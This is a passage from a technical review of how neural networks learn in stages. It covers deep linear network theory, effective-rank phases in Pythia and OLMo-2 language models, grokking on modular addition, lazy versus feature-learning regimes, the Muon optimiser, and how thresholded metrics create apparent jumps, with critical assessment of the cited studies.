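*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) used this solution to explain why children generally learn to tell animals from plants before they learn to tell one kind of animal from another. Its smallest example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network receives an item and has to produce its properties. In the version with seven properties, all four items share one, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one of its own, such as flying for the canary.

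The singular values of this table of properties are in the ratio 2.65 to 1.73 to 1 to 1. The strongest mode is what all the items have in common, and the second separates animals from plants. The last two separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. If we use these values as strengths, with the simulation's starting value of 0.0001, the half-times are 1.9, 2.8, 4.6 and 4.6. The network learns the last two distinctions at the same time because they are equally strong.

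This order produces temporary mistakes. Consider the network's belief that a salmon can fly, on a scale where 1 means yes:

- At the start it is 0.
- When the network has learned only what the items share, it is 0.25 for every item, since one item in four can fly.
- When the network can also tell animals from plants, it rises to 0.5 for both animals and falls to 0 for both plants.
- When the network can tell birds from fish, it returns to 0 for the salmon and reaches 1 for the canary.

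The total loss falls throughout training, even though this prediction gets worse for about half of it. A single-layer network with the same inputs never shows this kind of temporary worsening, because it learns every mode at the same relative rate.

To show that the result holds beyond this example, Saxe and colleagues generated properties from a tree. Each property starts with a random value at the root and has a small chance of flipping at every branch between the root and the items. They proved that distinctions near the root always have larger singular values than distinctions near the leaves. If every node has the same large number of branches, the time to learn a level is roughly proportional to the square root of its number of nodes. With 16 branches per node, each level therefore takes about four times as long to learn as the one above it.

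The network learns distinctions in order of strength rather than breadth. Saxe and colleagues constructed other sets of items in which the groups at a middle level of the hierarchy differ sharply from one another. The distinctions at that level then have the largest singular values, so the network learns them before the broader ones.

Noise in the data also affects which structure counts as strong. Saxe and colleagues hid a category in a large random table of items and properties and calculated whether the network's singular vectors would reflect it. If the category is below a certain size, the singular vectors have no overlap with it, however long training lasts. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties is just above this threshold. For that category, Saxe and colleagues' formula gives a correlation of only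 0.48 between the learned direction for the items and the true one, although they describe the category as easy to learn. For a category of 100 items and 100 properties, the correlation is 0.95.

All these results assume that inputs vary equally in every direction, which real inputs do not. The *Supplementary Information* extends the solution to inputs with unequal variances, provided that their main directions match those of the modes. The learning time then depends on 1/(sλ), where λ is the variance of the inputs along the mode. A network can therefore be slow to learn a direction that matters for the task because the inputs vary little along it. In one example, a network has to report how much wider a rectangle is than it is tall. The more closely width and height are correlated, the less their difference varies and the longer the network takes to learn, even though the correct answers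 are rescaled to have the same spread in every case.

If the network has to reproduce its own input, s and λ are equal and the time depends on 1/λ², so a direction with half the variance takes about four times as long to learn. "Strong directions first" is true in the simplest sense here, because a direction's strength in the data is also its strength in the task.

### The effect of noise in training

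The exact solutions leave out the noise of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. This noise could in principle make the network start learning weak modes early, or move it off a plateau before the weights have aligned.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, trained a six-layer linear network to reproduce a matrix with five singular values. Both ordinary and stochastic gradient descent learned the five modes in descending order of singular value, with plateaus in between, but the stochastic version took longer.

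Their equations explain why the noise has so little effect. In a two-layer network with error-free targets, the size of the random fluctuations along a mode is proportional to u(s − u). This is close to zero before the mode starts to grow and again once the network has learned it, so the noise can't easily start a mode's growth and can't undo a mode the network has learned. If the targets contain errors, the mode keeps fluctuating around its final value after the network has learned it.

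This result is derived from a continuous approximation to training, and it assumes that the layers stay balanced and the modes do not mix. Corlouer and colleagues tested the predictions in networks that met these assumptions only roughly. The networks learned the modes in the predicted order, but the predicted timing was less accurate. In one comparison, stochastic gradient descent took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the approximation took about 30.

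The fluctuations also show which mode the network is learning. With error-free targets, they peak when a two-layer network has learned half of a mode, or when a four-layer network has learned 60 per cent of it. In the four-layer experiments, the predicted peaks matched when the modes rose. But measuring the fluctuations along a mode requires knowing the singular vectors of the target matrix, which Corlouer and colleagues knew only because they had built the task.

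## The view that networks spread out first and concentrate later

In the linear example, the effective rank of the hidden activations fell at first and then rose until training ended. In large language models it also falls and then rises, but Li and colleagues found that it falls again later, while the models are still improving. The theory of linear networks trained on squared error does not predict this late fall.

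### Three phases in public language models

Li and colleagues measured checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. For their main results, they gave each checkpoint 15,000 passages of web text of up to 512 tokens each. They recorded the last layer's activations for the final token of each passage, because the model uses these to predict the next token.

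They computed the effective rank of these activations and fitted a power law to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, with the i-th eigenvalue proportional to i^(−α). If α is 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and if α is 2, it is a hundredth. A larger α means that the leading directions hold more of the variance.

Training had three phases by both measures:

1. The effective rank fell quickly during learning-rate warm-up, the opening part of training in which the learning rate climbs to its full value. At step 1,000, OLMo-2 7B still produced repetitive text that ignored the context.
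2. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold. Li and colleagues call this the "entropy-seeking" phase.
3. It fell again as variance concentrated along the leading directions, in what they call the "compression-seeking" phase.

The pattern also appeared with other texts, sample sizes and passage lengths, and in the middle layers, so it is unlikely to be an accident of how the activations were sampled. The sequence may not end after three phases, since OLMo-2 7B showed signs of another expansion and concentration late in training.

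These results concern how many directions the model uses. They provide less evidence about the other two claims, because the second and third phases are gradual and neither measure identifies which directions the model learned first.

Other researchers have found parts of the same sequence. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, a model trained on time series from random weights went through the collapse and then the expansion, while a model already trained on language seemed to skip the collapse. *Logic Before Language* compared models first trained on formal derivations with models that weren't. Their effective ranks differed most in the concentration phase, when the models trained on derivations used far fewer directions. But *NITP* (2026) reports a fall without a recovery under ordinary next-token training, so the expansion doesn't appear in every measurement.

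How spread out a network's representations are before training depends on its random starting weights. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, measured how many directions the tokens of a single document vary along, using a count similar to effective rank. In the deeper layers of 156 untrained networks, the count was mostly very low when the starting weights were small and very high when they were large. Eight trained models from five families all had counts near 117, although their layers had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions. So a trained model whose variance is concentrated can still use about a hundred directions within one document.

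### What the models learn in each phase

Li and colleagues compared the predictions of five Pythia models with simple word statistics to find out what the expansion is for. The statistics came from an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training text and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, these runs were at most five tokens long in 89 per cent of cases, so the ∞-gram predictions mostly reflect short phrases.

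The Pythia models' agreement with this reference rose during the expansion phase, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed low for much of the expansion phase and climbed sharply around when the agreement stopped rising, so most of the improvement came during the concentration phase. Accuracy on the SciQ science questions improved in both phases.

Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short phrases while their representations expand and learn to use longer contexts while their representations concentrate. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain. A TriviaQA question may be a single sentence asking for a fact, so a model could get better at answering it by storing more facts. Li and colleagues did not vary context length to separate these explanations.

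Li and colleagues also report that SciQ accuracy was higher when effective rank was lower, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.89 in the five Pythia models. But accuracy rises throughout training, so it will correlate negatively with anything that mostly falls. Successive checkpoints of one run are also far from independent, which makes the correlations' very small p-values hard to interpret. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational and say that establishing a causal link would need further work. They did not, for example, prevent a model's representations from concentrating and test whether its TriviaQA accuracy still rose.

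### How a small model can expand and then concentrate

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a model small enough to analyse. It is a two-layer linear network like those in the previous section, except that it predicts one of several tokens and trains on cross-entropy, the −ln q loss used for language models.

Let F be the matrix of representations, with one row per example, and let W be the output weights. Let E be the error, a matrix that holds, for each example and token, the correct probability (1 or 0) minus the predicted one. With time measured as steps times step size, gradient descent gives

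dF/dt = EWᵀ

dW/dt = FᵀE

These have the same form as the equations for a and b. If the two layers start balanced, they share the same directions and the same singular values. The singular value σᵢ of direction i then changes at the rate

dσᵢ/dt = gᵢσᵢ

where gᵢ is the amount of error that lies along that direction.

Frequent tokens separate first because every example of a token pulls on that token's output weights. At the start of training, the model gives all tokens about the same probability, so each example pulls about equally hard, and a token with 100 examples gets roughly 100 times the pull of a token with one.

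The second property is that a direction grows in proportion to its existing strength. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the model preferentially stores new information in directions that are already dominant. But proportional growth alone doesn't concentrate a representation. If every gᵢ were the same, all the singular values would grow by the same factor and the effective rank would stay constant. The ratio of the first singular value to the second rises only while g₁ is larger than g₂, that is, while more of the remaining error lies along the dominant direction than along the second. The theorem does not show when this happens. In the simulation, it began after about 200 steps.

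During those first 200 steps, the representations and weights of the frequent tokens lined up and separated, and then the representation expanded as the model became more confident about them. When the rare tokens began to separate, no unused directions were left, so the model reused existing ones, and the strongest directions grew fastest.

Li and colleagues then removed the ingredients of the model in turn:

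| Loss | Token frequencies | Fewer dimensions than needed? | Effective rank after the first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Uneven | Yes | Rises, then falls |
| Cross-entropy | Even | Yes | Keeps rising |
| Cross-entropy | Uneven | No | Keeps rising |
| Squared error | Even | Yes | Rises quickly and levels off |
| Squared error | Uneven | Yes | Rises quickly and levels off |

In the version without a bottleneck, the representation has three dimensions for four tokens. Three are enough because adding the same amount to all four scores leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

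The squared-error results agree with the theory in the previous section, where a direction stops growing once it reaches its target. Cross-entropy has no such target, because a model can always lower its loss on a correctly predicted token by raising that token's score further, so a strong direction can keep growing. This difference may be why deep linear networks do not show the late concentration found in language models.

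Language models meet all three conditions. They train on cross-entropy, some words are far more common than others, and a typical model has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand dimensions. The simulation shows that these conditions can produce the sequence, but not that they cause it in a language model. The proofs also assume that the inputs are perpendicular to one another, so learning one example does not affect the others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and leave transformers, the nonlinear architecture these models use, to future work. They have no comparable control at full scale, such as a language model trained on text with evened-out token frequencies.

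In language models, the early collapse coincides with warm-up, so the changing learning rate might have caused it. The small model's equations have a constant learning rate and still produce an early phase in which directions align, so alignment at least does not require warm-up.

### The comparison with precipitation

*Deep Learning and Precipitation Reactions*, an online essay, presents a more general version of this view by comparing training to the formation of crystals. When solutions of silver nitrate and sodium chloride mix, tiny clusters of silver chloride form, and most break up again. A few become large enough to survive and grow by attracting more ions, and the crystals slowly rearrange into a more stable form.

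The essay proposes a similar sequence for features, which it defines as directions in the activations that correspond to a meaningful property of the input and affect what the model does:

1. **Seeding.** Random weights happen to respond slightly to many patterns in the data, which gives the network many weak candidate features.
2. **Amplification.** Candidates that reduce the loss more get larger updates, so a few grow quickly and similar but weaker ones stop growing.
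3. **Cleanup.** Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removes leftover features that contribute little. The essay regards this step as common but not universal.

The argument comes from a doctoral student in a quantum chemistry lab who has two degrees in mathematics. The student describes it as somewhat non-rigorous and reports no new experiments, so it is best treated as a hypothesis.

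Amplification is the best-supported part. In the equations for deep linear networks and for Li and colleagues' small model, growth is proportional to existing strength. But this growth doesn't depend on anything like the formation of a stable cluster. In chemistry, random motion must carry a cluster over an energy barrier before it can grow. In a linear network with small starting weights, a mode grows exponentially from the first step, without a barrier or noise. The essay's claim that noisy gradient descent on a non-convex loss will generically show all three steps is therefore too strong. Corlouer and colleagues' linear networks had both noise and a non-convex loss, but the modes grew one after another with no cleanup afterwards.

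The essay also has no stage that corresponds to the long expansion in language models. Its first two steps could describe a random, spread-out start followed by a collapse, and cleanup could describe the final concentration, but a two- to threefold rise in between does not fit easily. Concentration also does not have to mean that weak features disappear, since Pythia-1B's SciQ score held up after the model's ten strongest directions were removed.

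The comparison would be more useful if it led to tests, such as training networks from different random starts. If chance decides which of several equally good candidates grows, these networks should end up with different features. Linear theory predicts that they will learn the same modes in the same order, except where modes are equally strong.

### Grokking

In 2022, Power and colleagues described small transformers that learned their training examples almost perfectly but did well on new examples only thousands of steps later. They called this grokking. A standard task is addition modulo 97, where sums wrap around to 0 at 97, so 90 plus 10 gives 3. The network trains on some of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers and is tested on the rest.

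Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a one-layer transformer does this type of addition. It represents each number a by waves such as cos(wa) and sin(wa), for a few frequencies w, and combines them with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" divides training into three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs, then builds a wave-based method while still relying on memory. Finally, weight decay removes the memorised solution in a cleanup phase. Test accuracy jumps suddenly, but the method behind it develops gradually. Grokking is the clearest small-scale case for late concentration because the final solution is known and uses only a few frequencies.

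### Does concentration lead to grokking?

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tracked concentration during grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer with 128-dimensional representations on 20 per cent of the pairs for addition modulo 97. Every 200 steps, they measured the entropy of the variance shares and divided it by its largest possible value, ln 128, to get a number between 0 and 1. Raising 128 to the power of that number gives the effective rank.

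Over ten runs with different random seeds, the networks fitted the training pairs within about 500 steps and reached 99 per cent test accuracy after 14,360 steps on average. The normalised entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to 0.61 when the networks grokked, which corresponds to a drop in effective rank from about 44 to 19. The entropy kept falling slowly afterwards.

The representations were thus spread out at the start and concentrated at the end, but they did not expand in between. Li and colleagues' explanation for concentration does not apply here, because all 97 answers are about equally common and 128 dimensions are more than enough to separate them. If both results are right, networks can concentrate for more than one reason. Weight decay, which was strong in these runs, is an obvious candidate for the cause here.

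In five further runs, Truong and colleagues checked which structure the representation was concentrating into. They correlated each of its ten strongest directions with the wave that matched it best, then averaged the results. The average rose from 0.12 at the start to 0.62 at grokking. The match improved as the entropy fell (correlation −0.82), which links the loss of directions to the formation of the solution.

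However, a network can concentrate without grokking. Truong and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without a transformer's attention mechanism, on addition modulo 41. Its normalised entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far lower than in any transformer that grokked, but its test accuracy was still near zero after 80,000 steps. Its strongest directions barely matched the waves. A transformer grokked the same task after about 1,600 steps.

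Truong and colleagues also claim that grokking follows once the entropy drops below 0.609, and that this drop came first in every run. Their own figures contradict this. The threshold is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. A run that grokked at 0.654 while its entropy was steadily falling had presumably not yet reached 0.609. In all ten runs, the entropy did fall by more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps at some point before grokking, with an average lead of 1,020 steps. When the task was to combine reorderings of five objects, a fall of this size came before grokking in only five of ten runs.

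They use the distance from the threshold to predict how many steps remain:

remaining steps ≈ 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65

When entropy is 0.1 above the threshold, the formula predicts about 5,500 remaining steps. The fit explains 54 per cent of the variation in remaining time, and a single prediction has a 95 per cent margin of about 6,000 steps either way. The paper reports a much smaller error, 3 to 4 per cent, for predictions made just before grokking. Entropy predicted the remaining time better than the size of the weights or the training accuracy, but the paper does not compare it with the simplest predictor, the number of steps already taken.

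Truong and colleagues tested whether concentration helps to cause grokking by changing the training in a way meant to prevent concentration. At each step they made a second version of every representation, mixing 90 per cent of the original with 10 per cent of another example's representation from the batch, and trained the network to give the right answer from both versions. Grokking came later, after an average of 19,420 steps instead of 14,360 (p = 0.044).

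This is weak evidence that concentration was the cause. Truong and colleagues state that mixing kept the entropy from falling below the threshold, but all ten networks still grokked. If mixing did keep the entropy from falling that far, networks can grok without crossing the threshold.

The mixing also has little direct effect on entropy. Mixing random pairs in these proportions multiplies the whole covariance matrix by 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, on average, which leaves each direction's share of the variance unchanged. Any effect on concentration must therefore come from the altered loss changing how the network learns, and that change could delay grokking for reasons unrelated to concentration. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule out such side effects, and they avoid calling the result fully causal.

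In a second version of the experiment, Truong and colleagues also rescaled the weights to match their usual size at each point in training. Of 30 networks, 28 grokked, after an average of 22,664 steps. The delay is statistically much clearer in this version, and they take it as evidence that concentration matters more than the size of the weights. But they did not test rescaling without mixing, so the rescaling itself could have caused part of the delay.

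### Escape by noise

A competing explanation is that a barrier causes the delay. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) argues that a network can get stuck in a solution that lacks some modes until the noise of stochastic gradient descent pushes it out.

Deep linear networks have no such traps when they train on squared error alone, but a penalty on the squared weights can create them if there are at least three layers. Suppose a mode has strength s, the network has learned an amount u of it, and the penalty has strength β. In a balanced three-layer network, the mode contributes

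½(s − u)² + (3β/2)u^(2/3)

to the total loss. When u is tiny, u^(2/3) is much larger than u, so the penalty rises faster than the error falls. With s = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the total is 0.320 at u = 0, rises to 0.326 at u = 0.017, and then drops to 0.233 at u = 0.56. Learning the mode is worthwhile, but gradient descent alone can't get past the small rise.

Ersoy and Wiesner borrow a theory from chemistry in which the logarithm of the average waiting time grows in proportion to the barrier height divided by the noise level. The noise level is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so larger batches or a lower learning rate should lengthen the delay exponentially.

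They tested this in a three-layer linear network with two modes. Starting from random weights, the network learned both modes in about 10 epochs (passes through the training data), without any delay. To produce a delay, they first trained the network with a penalty strong enough to remove a mode and then relaxed the penalty. The network took about 5,500 epochs to recover the missing mode. When they removed both modes, it recovered the first after more than 7,000 epochs and the second after more than 10,000. With only 25 training examples, the test error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply, a pattern that resembles grokking.

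Each mode has its own barrier, so a task should produce up to one delayed step for each singular value of the input-output correlation matrix. Every escape adds a direction to the input-output map. This account is closer to the view that networks learn directions one at a time, whereas Truong and colleagues describe a representation that loses directions. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because this account concerns the learned map and theirs concerns the activations.

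The waiting times followed the predicted line closely across five learning rates, with 50 runs at each. But the slope implies a barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner calculated for the easiest escape route. They attribute the difference to the network's many other weight directions. In their formula, however, that correction is proportional to the noise level, so it moves the line up or down without changing its slope, and the difference remains unexplained. At the penalty strength of 0.32 given for the main experiments, their formula also puts the weaker mode's contribution at 0.340 when the network has learned it and 0.320 when it has not, so the network would be escaping to a worse solution. A figure caption gives the penalty strength as 0.03.

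It is also doubtful that modular addition works this way. A network stuck behind a barrier should make little progress until it escapes, but Truong and colleagues' transformers matched the waves increasingly well throughout the delay. Those transformers also started from ordinary random weights, which led to no delay in Ersoy and Wiesner's experiment. Noise cannot be essential to every case, because Mallinar and colleagues showed in 2025 that a method with neither a neural network nor stochastic gradient descent also groks modular arithmetic. Ersoy and Wiesner themselves suggest that grokking may have several mechanisms.

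## The view that stages depend on the setup and the measure

The same network can learn the same data with or without plateaus, depending on its starting weights. Some optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, also remove the plateaus and can even make a network finish learning its weakest modes first. These results suggest that stages are a feature of particular training runs rather than a general law of learning. Whether stages appear also depends on the measure, because some measures hide real steps and others show steps where learning is gradual.

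### The lazy regime

In a two-layer linear network, a and b are the weights of a mode, u = ab is the strength learned so far, and s is the correct strength. The equations for the two weights combine into

du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u)

If both weights start tiny, a² + b² is tiny too, and the plateau lasts until this sum grows. Large starting weights remove the plateau. Suppose a starts at 10 and b at 0. Then a² + b² starts at 100 and reaches only 100.3 by the time the network has learned a mode of strength 4, so the remaining error shrinks almost exactly as e^(−100t) from the first step.

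The weights also hardly move, with a ending at about 10.01 and b at 0.4. Since a connects the input to the hidden layer, the hidden representation stays almost the same throughout training, as it does by definition in the lazy regime. Large random weights have the same effect in a wide network. The hidden units' contributions to u mostly cancel at the start, but their squares add up, so every mode can start learning at once.

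As in a single-layer network, the network learns directions in sequence only if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The error along a direction with input variance λ shrinks at the rate (a² + b²)λ. The network still learns strong directions first, but a direction's strength now depends on the variance of the inputs along it rather than their correlation with the outputs.

*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single-layer linear model. The data contain three classes, with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the examples, and each class has its own direction in the inputs. With the paper's numbers, the model has learned half of each direction after 1.1, 1.6 and 2.1 units of time, respectively. It learns the most common class first, but progress on all three is fastest at the start.

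This also applies to nonlinear networks if they are wide enough. As the width grows without limit, the network becomes equivalent to kernel regression, a linear method with fixed features set by the starting weights. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reviews work showing that the spectrum of the starting kernel then determines which functions the network is biased towards, and that common architectures are strongly biased towards simple ones.

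### Changing the width, the singular values and the starting weights

The plateaus fade gradually as the starting weights get larger. With modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 and a starting value of 0.1 for each, the half-time formula gives 0.46, 0.74 and 1.10. The order is the same as before, but all three transitions have begun by time 0.2. Zhang and colleagues also found in simulations that larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus, and that at intermediate sizes the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex.

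They also varied the data and the width of two kinds of model, a two-layer linear network and linear attention. Linear attention is a simplified form of the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different tokens, and it consists of several units called heads. Each task had three singular values that followed a power law. Their ratio was 1 to 0.50 to 0.33 at an exponent of 1, and they were all equal at an exponent of 0.

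| Change | Linear network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| More hidden units or heads | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Singular values closer together | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
| Equal singular values | Only the first plateau remains | Shorter plateaus, but they remain |

The two models differ because their weights grow differently near zero. In the linear network, a weight grows in proportion to its size, so two modes of equal strength keep the ratio they started with and emerge together. In linear attention, growth is closer to

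dv/dt = v²

where v is the size of a head's weights. The solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t), where v₀ is the starting size. If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.005, the larger one reaches 1 at time 99, when the other has only reached 0.0099. A twofold head start has become a hundredfold lead. If the second head starts at 0.0099 instead, it has reached 0.5 by then, and the two emerge almost together. With more heads, the random starting sizes lie closer together, which explains why the plateaus get shorter.

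In linear attention, chance differences between the heads can produce plateaus even when the data have no dominant direction, so counting plateaus is not a reliable way to count the well-separated strengths in the data.

The arrangement of the starting weights matters as well as their size. Zhang and colleagues started a linear network with large weights of low rank plus a small random perturbation. The loss fell exponentially at first, with no initial plateau, and then alternated between plateaus and S-shaped drops. When the starting weights had exactly the rank that the task required, the loss fell exponentially throughout training. The network still ended with low-rank weights, the solution associated with feature learning, in which the hidden representation adapts to the task. An exponential loss curve can therefore accompany feature learning, although researchers often take it as a sign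 of lazy learning.

Grokking may also depend on the starting weights. Nam (2024), in *Inductive Bias from Layerwise Structure and Backpropagation in Neural Networks*, treats it as a change from the lazy regime to the feature-learning regime. Methods of setting the starting weights that put a linear network into the feature-learning regime also removed the delay before generalisation in practical models. Nam finds that the scale of the targets and inputs matters too. The ratio s/u₀ in the half-time formula explains the effect of the targets, since larger targets affect the separation of stages in much the same way as smaller starting weights.

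### The choice of optimiser

Gradient descent moves a weight matrix furthest along the directions in which the gradient has large singular values. Muon, a recent optimiser, makes the singular values of each update approximately equal, so it moves the matrix about as far along weak directions as along strong ones. Theorists usually study spectral gradient descent, a simpler version that drops Muon's momentum and makes the singular values exactly equal.

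Vasudeva and colleagues showed that spectral gradient descent learns all directions at the same rate until each reaches its final value. In their three-class example, the final weights are 0.80, 0.71 and 0.62, so the model finishes learning the rarest class first. Normalising the length of ordinary gradient steps does not equalise the rates, because it leaves the proportions between the directions unchanged.

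*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares the two methods in two-layer linear networks. With spectral gradient descent, both weights of a mode grow at a constant rate. If that rate is 1 and they start near zero, u equals t² until it reaches s at time √s. The next table shows this for strengths 4, 2 and 1, with the effective rank of the hidden activations calculated as before.

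| Time | Learned strength of the three modes | Loss | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near zero and equal | 10.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 8.84 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.41 | 2, 2, 1 | 2.00 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.00 | 2.60 |

Gradient descent reached the same final map through a collapse to nearly one direction and a later expansion. Here the task and the network are the same, but neither the plateaus nor the collapse occurs.

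Strong directions can finish before weak ones even when all are learned at equal rates. In Dragutinović and colleagues' analysis of linear attention, all the heads learn at the same time, but a head assigned to a direction with input variance λ finishes at a time proportional to λ^(−1/3). For variances of 4, 2 and 1, the finishing times are in the ratio 0.63 to 0.79 to 1. The strongest direction finishes first because the correct strength in this task is larger for directions with less variance, and the head needs longer to reach it.

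Experiments with Muon itself show some of the expected effects. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in 99 per cent of the training images. Colour dominated the strongest directions in the images, while the digits' shapes lay mostly in weaker ones. On images with misleading colours, the network did better when trained with Muon than with two other optimisers, especially early in training, which fits the idea that Muon learns weak directions sooner.

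Learning strong directions first can also help a network generalise. Dragutinović and colleagues built a task in which a network received the same four numbers in seven codes and had to produce the matching vectors through one of seven outputs. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of code and output. With stochastic gradient descent, the hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the true dimension of the task, and the network answered correctly on the unseen combinations. With spectral gradient descent, the network fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on the others, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank. The optimiser therefore affected the final representation as well as how the network reached it.

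These are small, constructed tasks, and Dragutinović and colleagues say that they leave open what Muon does at larger scale. But DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, was already trained with Muon, and there is some evidence from realistic text. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes work on text with very uneven token frequencies, in which models trained with Muon had more evenly spread singular values and learned rare classes better than models trained with Adam, the long-standing default. Pythia and OLMo-2 were trained with versions of Adam, so the phases seen in them may not carry over to models trained with Muon.

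### Jumps that come from the metric

A measure with a threshold can make gradual learning look like steps. Suppose the errors along three directions shrink as e^(−4t), e^(−2t) and e^(−t), as they would in a lazy network, and a researcher counts a direction as learned when its error falls below 10 per cent. The count jumps from 0 to 1 at time 0.58, to 2 at 1.15 and to 3 at 2.30. All three errors shrink smoothly from the start, so the jumps come from the threshold.

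Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a related argument in 2023 about emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is correct. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with independent probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. When p rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the score rises only from 0.1 to 11 per cent, but when p reaches 98 per cent, the score is 82 per cent. A model that improves steadily on each token can therefore seem to acquire the ability all at once. Their argument was about models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to successive checkpoints of one model.

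The choice of metric explains some jumps but probably not all. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed near chance until the model's pre-training loss fell below a particular level, even when they used continuous metrics.

A threshold also can't make a score fall while the quantity behind it improves on every example. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a fall in Pythia-160M's accuracy on a test of choosing between two names to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Accuracy dropped below chance early in training, meaning that the model favoured the wrong name more often than the right one, and then recovered. Over the same period, the model's loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.80 at step 5,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. The metric may have exaggerated the size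 of the dip in accuracy, but the model must have shifted towards the wrong name on at least some sentences.

### Many close stages add up to a smooth curve

Those who believe in stages can answer that a smooth total loss curve often contains real steps. Take a linear network with modes of strength 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90, each starting at 0.001. The modes reach half-strength at times 3.45, 3.61 and 3.78, but the first transition takes about 2.2 units of time. When the network has learned half of the first mode, it has learned 43 and 36 per cent of the other two, so the loss drops only once.

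Smaller starting weights would separate the modes, but only at unrealistically small values. The starting value would have to be about 10⁻³⁸ for the first transition to reach 90 per cent before the second reaches 10 per cent.

Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that language models learn discrete units of knowledge or skill, which they called quanta, roughly in order of how often each one is useful. If the frequencies follow a power law, the total loss does too. For example, if the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to 1/k² and a learning time proportional to k², a network that has learned 10 skills after 100 units of time will have learned 20 after 400. The skills it still lacks contribute a loss of roughly 1/10 in the first case and 1/20 in the second, so four times as much training halves the loss.

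The steps become harder to see as training goes on. The network learns the eleventh skill 21 per cent later than the tenth, but the hundred-and-first only 2 per cent later than the hundredth. If each skill follows the S-shaped curve of a mode and starts at a thousandth of its final strength, its transition takes 64 per cent of the time it needs to reach half that strength. Several transitions therefore overlap by the tenth skill, and dozens by the hundredth.

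Nam worked out this idea for a two-layer nonlinear network learning many small logic problems, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each problem is to determine whether a particular set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Nam's simplified model has a ready-made feature for each problem but learns the features' strengths through products of weights, as a deep linear network does. Nam used this model to derive how the network's loss falls with training time, data, parameters and computing power, and used an extended version to predict when the network's performance on each problem would suddenly improve.

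A power law in the total error is not evidence for the steps. If a lazy network learns the same skills and its error on the k-th one shrinks as e^(−t/k²), no skill has a plateau, but the total again halves when training time quadruples. Since both kinds of learning can produce the same loss curve, researchers have to look at the errors on individual skills to distinguish them.

### Looking for steps in the parts

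Optimiser noise alone is unlikely to explain the drops that Wang and colleagues found in the losses of individual tokens, because the same token improved at similar times in runs with different random seeds.

Wang and colleagues also used these learning times to change the training data. They ranked samples by the share of their tokens that a 290-million-parameter reference model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They continued training from step 2,000 with more of the high-ranked samples and fewer of the low-ranked ones. The validation loss fell 11 per cent faster than with the original mixture. The learning times are therefore useful, but the faster fall in loss doesn't show that the drops are abrupt. A model that learned each token gradually could also benefit from training on the right samples at the right time.

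The shape of the drops does not quite match the linear theory either. Wang and colleagues could line up early and late drops by shifting them in time, without stretching them. In a deep linear network, a mode that takes twice as long to learn also takes about twice as long to transition. If the drops have the same width for all tokens, late drops are sharper relative to the time before them than the theory predicts.

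Kangaslahti and colleagues searched for breakthroughs after the average loss had flattened in their small addition model. Among the groups they found by splitting each example's loss by direction, 35.5 per cent had a breakthrough after step 1,000. None of the groups based on plain loss curves did. But they marked the start of a breakthrough where the change in a curve accelerates most. Even a gradual curve has such a point, so the percentage reflects when change accelerated most, not how sudden it was. For each direction, they also left out the examples whose loss rose along it, on average 2,361 of 5,000, which removed many cases where learning one thing made another worse.

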